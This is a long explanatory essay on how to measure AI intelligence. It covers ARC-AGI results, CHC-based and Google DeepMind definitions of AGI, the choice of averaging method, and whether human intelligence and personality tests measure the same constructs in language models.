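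That shows familiarity with ARC-AGI, but not how much the familiarity raised the score. Scores on different versions are more informative. In November 2026 Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. If the grid puzzles measured a general ability to deal with anything new, a model this good at them should have made more progress in the games. The harness may account for part of the gap, and the games require exploration and planning, which the puzzles do not, but practice on grid puzzles would produce the same pattern.

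Some small systems have much less prior experience, and their developers can say exactly what it was. Isaac Liao's CompressARC starts with no training and learns from one puzzle at a time, yet ARC Prize reports that it solves roughly 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that learned from scratch in an hour and a half, using only about a thousand ARC puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and costs far less than a cent per puzzle. Such systems might be very efficient by Chollet's formula, but their designers built in much of what the systems needed for this type of puzzle, as Sanghi and Dowe had done for number series.

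### More intelligence

The strongest evidence for greater intelligence comes from the private games of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. It wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand and used them to plan. Brute force cannot explain this result, because trying many moves would have lowered the score. Astra very likely worked out a good deal about each game as it played. ARC Prize considers Astra a step change but does not claim it is artificial general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

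The percentage of puzzles solved is not enough to tell whether Astra is also more intelligent by Chollet's definition, because his formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, and developers do not publish enough to estimate either. For example, GPT-6.2 scores less than twice as high as the released version of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, so if it needed more than twice as much prior knowledge and relevant training, it is less efficient on those puzzles. The scores are good evidence that current systems can solve many unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence that they learn from little experience, which was the ability Chollet set out to measure.

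The foundation says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and it replaces each version as the gap closes. ARC-AGI is therefore open to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's objection to Detterman, that such a test measures only this gap. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require test-takers to invent new ideas. Its first scores may be more informative than later ones, because developers will have had little chance to train their models on anything like it.

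## The theory behind IQ tests used to define artificial general intelligence

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system handles unfamiliar puzzles and games. A system could do well on them without knowing any history, understanding speech or remembering yesterday's conversation. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much broader test based on CHC theory, the hierarchy of abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory, wrote the paper with 32 others, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus.

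### Ten abilities at ten percent each

Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100 percent and counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
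| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities that lack some direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick the nonsense words out of a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
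| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the flat shape that will not fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's largest gain was in on-the-spot reasoning, which is close to fluid reasoning. The model got full marks for deduction, planning and judging what other people know, half marks for finding rules, and none for working out a hidden rule from feedback. The sample task for this last skill is card sorting, and Haznitrama and colleagues found that models came closest to human performance on a task of that type. The zero may therefore depend on how the examiners gave the test.

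Neither model earned any points for storing new information. Both lost four of the ten points for retrieval because they hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. In one sample question, the examiner asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the system should reply that he never fought there. Both models earned speed points only for reading, writing and simple arithmetic.

The sample tasks are only illustrations. Hendrycks and colleagues specify what a system should be able to do, but let examiners choose the best tests available and mark the answers by hand. They expect this approach to last longer than a fixed set of questions, which developers can train for, but it means two examiners may give the same system different total scores.

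Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no model released in 2026 has an official score. A current model would probably score higher than 57 percent. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved 95 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC-AGI challenge as part of on-the-spot reasoning. But those puzzles do not test long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 was weakest.

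The lack of newer scores became more noticeable in September 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed for defining AGI.

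Whether AI has reached AGI can depend on how AGI is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that it has, because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. The CHC-based definition did not support it, because that definition requires the whole range of abilities. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, but this result follows directly from GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage.

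### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Suppose that one system scores 50 percent on each of two abilities and another scores 90 and 10 percent. Whether they are equally good overall depends on how the examiner averages the scores:

| Method | 50 and 50 | 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by two | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean: multiply them and take the square root | 50 | 30 |
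| Harmonic mean: divide two by the sum of 1/score | 50 | 18 |
| Lowest score | 50 | 10 |

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean. With each of GPT-5's scores as a percentage of the maximum for that ability:

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the same ten numbers. One of them is 0, so the product and the mean are both 0. The mean would be 0 even if GPT-5 had perfect scores on the other nine abilities.

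With an arithmetic mean, a point gained in mathematics makes up for a point lost in memory, however low the memory score already is. With a geometric mean, equal proportional gains count equally, so raising one score from 10 to 20 is worth as much as raising another from 50 to 100. If the overall score is the lowest individual score, gains in other abilities cannot raise it.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area and that the arithmetic mean hides failures. Instead of choosing one alternative, Fourati uses a formula that covers a whole range of them:

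M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which amounts to measuring the area under a curve. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 percent and GPT-5's from 58 to 24 percent, although the table of abilities gives GPT-5's original total as 57 percent.

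Fourati lists GPT-5's geometric mean as 16, not 0, because the calculation replaces zeros with a very small number. The figure is not meaningful because it depends heavily on which number is used. With the ten scores above, one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 15, while one hundredth gives 39. The area measure is less sensitive to this choice, and would be about 22 percent for GPT-5 if the zero were kept.

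Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total could mislead. A system with a kind of amnesia, scoring zero for memory storage, could still score 90 percent overall. The area measure would give this system about 36 percent. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, a comparison that fits the geometric mean better than the arithmetic mean they use.

The right average depends on the work. Translating a letter requires almost no long-term memory, so a system's skill with language makes up for its lack of it. Running a project for several months requires language, planning and memory, and failure in any of them can ruin the project, much as a weak executive process can make a person fail a test item in process overlap theory. Fourati's case for balance is therefore good for long, complicated work but weaker for AI systems in general.

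As further support, Fourati says that GPT-5's 24 percent is close to its ARC-AGI-2 results of 10 to 18 percent. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved has no fixed relation to an average across ten abilities.

Another problem with the area measure is that it depends on how the abilities are divided. Some versions of CHC theory treat memory storage and retrieval as one ability. If examiners did the same, GPT-5 would score 20 percent on that ability and would have no zeros. The arithmetic mean of its nine scores would be 61 percent, only a little higher than before, but the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54 percent. Dividing the abilities further has the opposite effect. When Fourati took the geometric mean of the skills within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for that ability fell from 70 to 19 percent.

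The arithmetic mean depends less on which abilities are listed but more on how they are weighted. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 percent each and the other seven abilities shared 40 percent, GPT-5's total would be 74. If those three shared 10 percent and the others 90, it would be 46. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

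### Google DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (March 2026), proposes a framework of ten faculties with no total score. The team included Shane Legg, who had helped devise the universal measure of intelligence, and Isaac Galatzer-Levy, who had given Wechsler's scale to language models. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generating outputs such as speech or text, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties.

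Factor analysis of test scores is only a small part of the basis for Burnell and colleagues' list of ten abilities. They also drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, which is probably why the list includes attention and metacognition, neither of which is a separate ability in the CHC-based list. They left out speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks, and they would measure it separately.

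Their procedure has three stages:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should differ in format and difficulty, stay private so that developers cannot train on them, and undergo an independent audit.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults who represent the population and have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its profile.

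The human sample addresses a weakness in the earlier approach. Burnell and colleagues object that existing efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues', lack robust comparisons with people. Some of Hendrycks and colleagues' sample questions, such as those about the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule or the role of Iran's Guardian Council, would defeat many people with a degree. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 percent represents someone highly proficient in everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Without results from people, nobody can tell how many adults would reach 57 percent or 100 percent.

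A system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties would be more versatile than most adults. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as matching at least half of the people in the sample, which is true of each faculty separately, but few people would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair correlated 0.5, about as strongly as tests given to people usually do, it would be about one in 11.

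Burnell and colleagues illustrated the profiles with hypothetical systems because many of the necessary tests did not exist. Burnell and Kelly (2026) wrote in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that the gaps in testing were largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five abilities, with submissions due in April.

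In November 2026 three of the people who wrote the framework helped to produce a different kind of test. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 easy questions about text and pictures, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to answer consistently over repeated attempts and four versions of each question. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 percent.

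Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, which agrees with the weakness with images that other researchers had found. However, Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had failed at least once during selection, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presents the exam as a test of reliability. The exam covers 20 kinds of elementary task and does not provide the profile of ten faculties that the framework calls for.

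### Differences between people as a guide to machines

A definition of AGI based on CHC theory may leave out important abilities that a machine lacks. The theory comes mainly from factor analysis, which can only detect abilities on which people differ. If all adults had some ability to the same degree, it would not affect the correlations between their scores, however important it was. For instance, almost everyone knows that a cup still exists after someone puts a box over it, but a machine may not know this.

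Abilities may also be connected differently in machines than in people. A person who had never been able to store new memories could not have learned history or algebra, but GPT-5, which acquired its knowledge in training, scored zero for memory storage and 9 out of 10 for general knowledge. Musser gives another example in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. People with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics or play chess, but according to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning.

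Hendrycks and colleagues start from the premise that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They define AGI by comparison with a person, so a list of human abilities is a sensible place to begin, even if a mind could be built differently. They also include skills that human intelligence tests do not cover, such as producing short videos. These additions make the list more suitable for AI systems, but the century of research behind CHC theory supports only part of it.

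Burnell and colleagues accept more of the objection. They think some human abilities will probably be irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems will develop others that people lack. They claim that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some practical tasks that most people can do. They acknowledge that research is still needed to test this, which could be done by comparing systems' profiles with their performance at work.

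### Notes, search and calculators

A model that can search the internet may answer a history question correctly without remembering anything about the subject. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a false impression of generality. Search makes up for unreliable recall, and a very long input makes up for the model's inability to store what happened earlier. The researchers argue that long inputs are too expensive and unwieldy for work that lasts days or weeks.

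Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and people use the system as a whole. They are also interested in what a system can do rather than how it does it. They admit that this has awkward consequences, such as concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If the system can look things up, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison between people and machines fairer, but the test still does not measure what it originally did.

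The difference could decide whether a system scores zero for memory. Suppose an assistant saves an address to a file in the morning and reads it back correctly in the evening. On Burnell and colleagues' approach, it has kept track of the information if the file is part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues' position is less clear. They say that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for learning, but they also say that what is missing is a persistent store the system can update, and a file of notes is arguably such a store. Recalling an address does not show that the assistant could learn a new skill in the same way, so examiners would need to test both.

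### The values in a list of abilities

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object to the idea that AGI can have a purely technical definition. They call intelligence a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Anyone who lists the abilities that make up intelligence is also deciding which abilities are worth having. The same is true of defining AGI, and that decision can influence what companies build.

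They found several such choices in earlier definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, which leaves out unpaid work. Some definitions exclude physical tasks, while others require a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Most describe a single agent, although people solve many problems in groups. Many treat intelligence as skill in reaching goals, so they don't count the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing.

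Hendrycks and colleagues' definition appeared a year later and makes similar choices. It excludes movement and touch, tests one system at a time, and uses examples in English. Its history questions fall under the headings Europe, the United States, the world and art. One sample question about culture requires naming the president of the United States, and resembles the Army's questions about Crisco and Christy Mathewson. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures.

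Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI is not neutral even if it is meant only to give researchers a common language for comparing systems. The best standard for tracking progress may not be the best one for assessing risks, and institutions find it hard to change a measure once they have organised their work around it. Companies competing for the highest AGI score would have a reason to work on memory, which the definition includes, but little reason to work on anything it omits.

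This argument refutes any claim that a list of tests is neutral, but it does not make every result a matter of opinion. Values affect which tests go on the list and how much each one counts, while the system's answers determine whether it passes them. People who disagree about how much memory matters can still agree that GPT-5 could not recall an address from earlier in the day.

Because the list depends on values, it also matters who chooses it. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard when its authors profit from a particular result, since announcing AGI can affect company valuations, contracts and regulation. DeepMind is in this position because it develops the kind of systems its framework would assess. The independent audit that Burnell and colleagues recommend would help prevent biased scoring, but it would cover only the tasks and results, not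 DeepMind's choice of the ten faculties.

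## Whether a test measures the same thing in people and machines

Comparing people and AI systems on the same tasks, as Google DeepMind proposes, assumes that each task measures the same ability in both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that nobody has justified this assumption for intelligence or personality tests. They want researchers to stop giving human tests to AI systems and develop tests specifically for AI instead.

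### The argument against human tests

Sühr and colleagues imagine attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but if it shows 0, nobody will conclude that the robot is dead. Their case against human tests runs as follows:

1. Nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. A score is evidence of such an attribute only under a measurement model, which is a set of assumptions about how the attribute affects the answers.
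2. Test makers estimate the numbers in the measurement model from the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.
3. Language models do not belong to that population.
4. A measurement model that holds in one population may fail in another, so someone has to check it before using the test there.
5. Nobody has shown that it holds for language models.

If this is right, a high score is not strong evidence that a language model has the attribute the test measures in people. The attribute may affect the model's answers differently, or the model may not have it. Sühr and colleagues suggest that anxiety, for instance, may be meaningless for AI systems.

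The third premise gives the argument little support by itself. A thermometer tested in water can also be trusted in milk, because physicists understand why the liquid in the tube expands. The fourth premise matters because psychologists have no comparable explanation of how intelligence produces answers. Even so, the argument shows only that the usual interpretation of the scores lacks support, not that it is wrong. Nor does the argument justify the advice to stop using human tests, since researchers have to give a human test to language models to find out whether it works on them.

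### One score, two amounts of ability

A simple measurement model is:

score = intercept + loading × attribute + error

The intercept is the expected score of a test-taker whose attribute is 0. The loading is the number of points the score rises for each extra unit of the attribute, and the error covers everything else, such as lucky guesses. Suppose that a person and a language model both score 12, with no error, but that the intercept is 2 and the loading 1 for people, while the intercept is 8 and the loading 0.5 for language models:

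person: attribute = (12 − 2) / 1 = 10

language model: attribute = (12 − 8) / 0.5 = 8

Contamination could raise the intercept in this way, because it adds points regardless of the system's ability. Subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the comparison. If the person and the language model both had an attribute of 12, they would both score 14. If both had an attribute of 20, the person would score 22 and the language model only 18, so the test would now underrate the language model.

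Measurement invariance rules out such differences. Sühr and colleagues use a definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ the attribute, g the group, and F the distribution of scores. Under this condition, once we know how much of the attribute a test-taker has, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their score any better. Researchers also use weaker conditions. If the loadings are equal, an extra point means the same increase in the attribute in both groups, but the groups' averages can be compared only if the intercepts are equal too.

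Researchers cannot observe the attribute directly, so they compare the groups' scores on several subtests. If three subtests have loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and one group has more of the attribute but is otherwise the same, its leads on them should be in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, for example 9, 6 and 3 points. If its leads are instead 3, 6 and 9 points, something other than the attribute must be affecting the scores. Confirmatory factor analysis makes this comparison by fitting one measurement model to both groups, with the same loadings and intercepts, and checking whether the model would fit much better if each group had its own.

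### The Flynn effect

Psychologists have found that a test may not measure the same thing even in two generations of one country. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, compared results from people who had taken both an old and a new intelligence test. They usually scored higher on the old one, because the people whose results set its average had done worse. Flynn calculated that Americans had gained about 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, and that Dutch conscripts had gained about 20 on matrix puzzles in thirty years. Genes cannot have changed so much in that time, and researchers have suggested other causes, including longer schooling, better nutrition, smaller families and more practice with tests.

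Flynn doubted that people had become so much more intelligent. On Wechsler's test for children, Americans gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on the subtest that involves saying how two things are alike, but only about 2 on the arithmetic subtest. Both subtests depend substantially on g, so a rise in g alone would have raised both.

In 2004 the Dutch psychologist Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues formally tested for invariance in five comparisons between cohorts. One was between Dutch adults from the late 1960s and the late 1990s, on Wechsler's adult scale. Another was between Estonian schoolchildren from the 1930s and the 1990s, on a test descended from the Army tests. Invariance failed in all five. The later cohorts had gained more on some subtests, and less on others, than a change in the underlying abilities could explain. In some of the data, Wicherts and his colleagues could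 attribute part of the gain to those abilities once they allowed the intercepts of a few subtests to differ between cohorts.

This precedent supports the fourth premise. If testers have to check whether a test works the same way for Estonian children tested sixty years apart, they can hardly assume that it does for people and language models. But the partial successes suggest that some subtests may still be useful when a check fails.

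### Personality tests

Most of the checks on language models concern personality, not ability. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Sühr, Dorner and two colleagues, reported that language models often agreed with opposite statements, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". The usual scoring hides this because it reverses the scale for one of the statements and then averages the two. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model that strongly agrees with both gets 1 for "I am introverted" and 5 for "I am extraverted", so its average for extraversion is 3. In one reference sample, people's averages on five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the language model's score looks like an ordinary person's.

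According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Dorner and colleagues found that this tendency to agree shifted the answers of three language models by up to 1.5 points. The statements also did not group into the five traits found in people, although some of the scales had looked reliable.

In their later paper, for example, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-statement personality questionnaire 100 times. Among 470 people, the statement about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, meaning that open-mindedness accounted for 36 percent of the variation in their answers to it. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6 percent of the variation. The researchers had to leave out 18 statements because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

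In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared 365 British adults with three GPT models, each of which answered two questionnaires about 400 times. GPT-3.5's average score for sadistic cruelty was higher than people's, but its scores for different traits were not related in the same way. Its scores for honesty and humility rose with its scores for psychopathy (r = 0.41), whereas in people one fell as the other rose (r = −0.57). In the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers to the more general questionnaire, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, which have little in common except their wording. Peereboom and colleagues could not formally test for invariance, because that requires the expected factors to appear in each group first. The expected structure fitted even the human sample only moderately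 well, though people's answers still grouped in a recognisable way.

### Differences between people and processes within one

Peereboom and colleagues treated each language model as a population and each set of its answers as a different person. But the sets may be more like one person's answers on 400 occasions. If so, we could conclude much less from the missing factors, because a dimension on which people differ need not exist inside any one of them, as the Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues explained in 2003.

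Three invented typists illustrate the point:

| Typist | Slower day | Faster day |
|---|---|---|
| Ida | 30 words a minute, 8 errors | 34 words a minute, 10 errors |
| Jan | 50 words a minute, 5 errors | 54 words a minute, 7 errors |
| Kim | 70 words a minute, 2 errors | 74 words a minute, 4 errors |

Faster typists tend to be more accurate, so a factor analysis of many typists would find a dimension of typing skill. But each typist makes more errors on days when they type faster, so a psychologist who studied only one typist would find the opposite relation. Similarly, g is a dimension of differences between people, and finding it does not establish that each person uses a single general ability during a test.

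Peereboom and colleagues saw the difficulty, but replied that honesty and the dark traits should still have been negatively correlated even if a language model is like one individual. This reply is weak because, as with the typists, a correlation found across people can change direction within one person.

Other researchers avoid the problem by treating each language model as one test-taker. *Personality Without Persons?* reports that differences between language models accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in scores on tests of the same five traits, and that four of the traits were almost indistinguishable (r of at least 0.92). *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found one main dimension in language models' answers to dozens of questionnaires. This dimension had an absolute correlation of 0.91 with a measure of how socially desirable the answers were.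 Such questionnaires may largely measure how developers trained a language model to present itself.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) asks whether the tests or the language models are at fault. A statement such as "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for a system without a body, so a better questionnaire might still find stable dispositions. But language models may also have no stable dispositions, and a failed personality test cannot distinguish these possibilities.

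### Attitudes and actual behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models tests of sexism, racism and moral values. They also gave the models practical tasks related to each test: writing reference letters for male and female candidates, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advising on moral dilemmas.

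The test scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, language models that scored higher for sexism tended to score higher for racism (r = 0.47). But the scores' correlations with behaviour on the practical tasks were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism, so models that scored lower for these prejudices tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low for sexism, yet it filled letters for women with words about warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can hurt their chances of being hired.

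Jung and colleagues suggest that openly sexist or racist statements trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. The answers were also unstable. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers to the sexism test when the order of the options was reversed. The study used only one practical task for each test, so the scores might have matched other behaviour better. The tests did correlate with one another, and a researcher who checked only that would have wrongly concluded that they worked.

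Even a close match with the human pattern would not prove that a language model has the attribute, because language models learn from text written by people, including text about how traits go together. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, 14 language models used 272 people's answers on one psychological scale to predict their answers on six others. The predictions reproduced the correlations found in people and exaggerated them. The models had, in effect, learned which answers usually go together, which could produce a human-looking set of factors without any matching traits.

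Some apparent matches are also due to chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examined language models that stood in for people in surveys about work. On a questionnaire about job engagement, the similarity between the models' factors and people's averaged 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. But randomly rearranged data averaged 0.76, so most of the apparent agreement came from the structure of the questionnaire. The match was better on a questionnaire about job performance, where the factors found in people also appeared in the models' answers.

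### Chemistry questions and entrance exams

These results are weak evidence about intelligence tests. On a personality questionnaire, test-takers describe themselves, and a language model may describe itself wrongly or have nothing to describe. Ability tests use problems instead, and solving one is already a small sample of the performance the tester wants to measure.

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on ability. The researchers used a high-school chemistry test with 22 questions, taken by 931 students, and the 40 mathematical questions of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took each test 20 times. For every question, the researchers compared people and chatbots with the same score on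 the rest of the test. If their chances of answering correctly still differed, the question did not work in the same way for both groups.

On the chemistry test, students averaged about 71 percent and chatbots about 76 percent, but this similarity hid large differences:

| Question | What it required | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Follow the concentration of a solution through several steps | 43% | 92% |
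| 17 | Apply the conservation of matter to a whole experiment | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | Work out oxidation states | 37% | 80% |
| 6 | Interpret a representation of a solution | 92% | 48% |
| 14 | Calculate a mass from a volume of gas in several stages | 83% | 46% |

The more reliable of Zeinfeld and colleagues' two statistical methods flagged ten questions on each test. To check for false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with random groups of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. This method then flagged nothing on the entrance exam, and most of the chemistry questions it had originally flagged also passed this check. The other method produced many more false alarms, and it appears to reverse which group each question favours, since the eight chemistry questions it lists as favouring chatbots are exactly the eight on which students did better.

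The chatbots' difficulty with diagrams and symbols may mean that the chemistry test measures several abilities, which chatbots have in different proportions from students. In that case the total score is misleading, but groups of similar questions might still be comparable. The sample is also limited, because the 120 sets of chatbot answers came from only six systems, and the older ones did much worse than the newer ones. The method also cannot detect an advantage that affects every question equally. If the whole test had leaked into the training data and raised scores on every question by the same amount, each question would still look normal compared with the rest of the test.

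A test may not work the same way for a language model in two languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated questions with the English originals, allowing for overall differences between languages. On average, 48.3 percent of the questions in a school mathematics benchmark and 31.8 percent of those in MMLU were relatively easier or harder in translation. For Swahili, the figures were 63 and 69 percent. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found similar problems between language models on a personality test that they answered in imitation of particular people. In the pairs of models it compared, between 17 and 22 of the 44 statements had different loadings, meaning that they differed in how strongly they were related to the trait they were meant to measure. Researchers therefore cannot treat language models as one uniform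 group when comparing them with people.

### The web of predictions around a construct

A test can pass every check for invariance and still measure something other than intelligence. In 1955 the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes this network as a web of lawful relationships connecting the construct to its measures and to the outcomes it should predict. For human intelligence, the network includes the positive manifold, the stability of scores over many years and their correlation with school grades.

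Only parts of this web of relationships have carried over to language models. Scores on different benchmarks correlate, but scores on NeuroCognition's matrix images, unlike people's scores on matrix puzzles, poorly predicted performance on other tests. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers need such a network before they can claim that a benchmark measures an ability like reasoning.

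Sühr and colleagues explain why correlations among benchmarks are not enough to show that a test measures intelligence in machines. Suppose language models that do well on older tests also do well on a new test of machine intelligence. If the older tests measure how much computation went into training, this agreement counts against the new test. Researchers would have to connect its scores with things that indicate intelligence in people.

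Borsboom has proposed a stricter standard, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations alone cannot establish this, since shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages. If someone can first say what the attribute is, Borsboom's condition may be easier to investigate in machines than in people, because developers can change a language model's training data or parameters and test it again, while psychologists can seldom change a person's intelligence to see what happens to the score.

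### Using scores without a shared construct

Testers can defend human tests by claiming only what the scores have been shown to predict. Thorndike recommended this in 1921, and a company choosing an AI system may not care whether a score reflects intelligence if it predicts how well the system will work. This defence is sound, but the predictions have to hold among AI systems. The attitude tests' predictions did not hold. NeuroCognition's overall score did better, but it predicted only scores on other benchmarks.

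A bar exam result that predicts how a person will practice law may not predict how an AI system will perform. Sühr and colleagues contrast reports that GPT-4 had passed the exam with an incident in Wyoming, where a judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had invented. Law graduates who pass the exam rarely invent cases, so the exam does not need to test for it. One incident does not establish how often AI systems do this, but it shows that an exam for people can omit a failure that matters in machines.

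Another defence is that ranking test-takers requires less than measuring them. Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new versions of the test sets for two well-known image recognition benchmarks. The systems' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed much the same. In the measurement model, if all test-takers have the same intercept and the same positive loading, the ranking will be right apart from error, whatever those two values are. It can be wrong if the intercept or loading differs between test-takers. In the earlier example, a language model with an attribute of 9 scores 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 12.5 and ranks above a person with an attribute of 10, who scores 12.

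Sühr and colleagues accept this defence for systems trained on the same data. Rankings become less stable when the data differ, and no person has learned from the same data as a language model. Rankings of language models can also depend on the choice of questions. Sühr and colleagues report that MMLU has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. Suppose one language model gets 80 percent right in chemistry and 50 percent in law, while another has the reverse. The first scores 54 percent overall and the second 76 percent, although both average 65 percent across the two subjects. Hardy and colleagues warn that noise in leaderboard totals makes it unclear when a higher rank reflects a real difference in capability.

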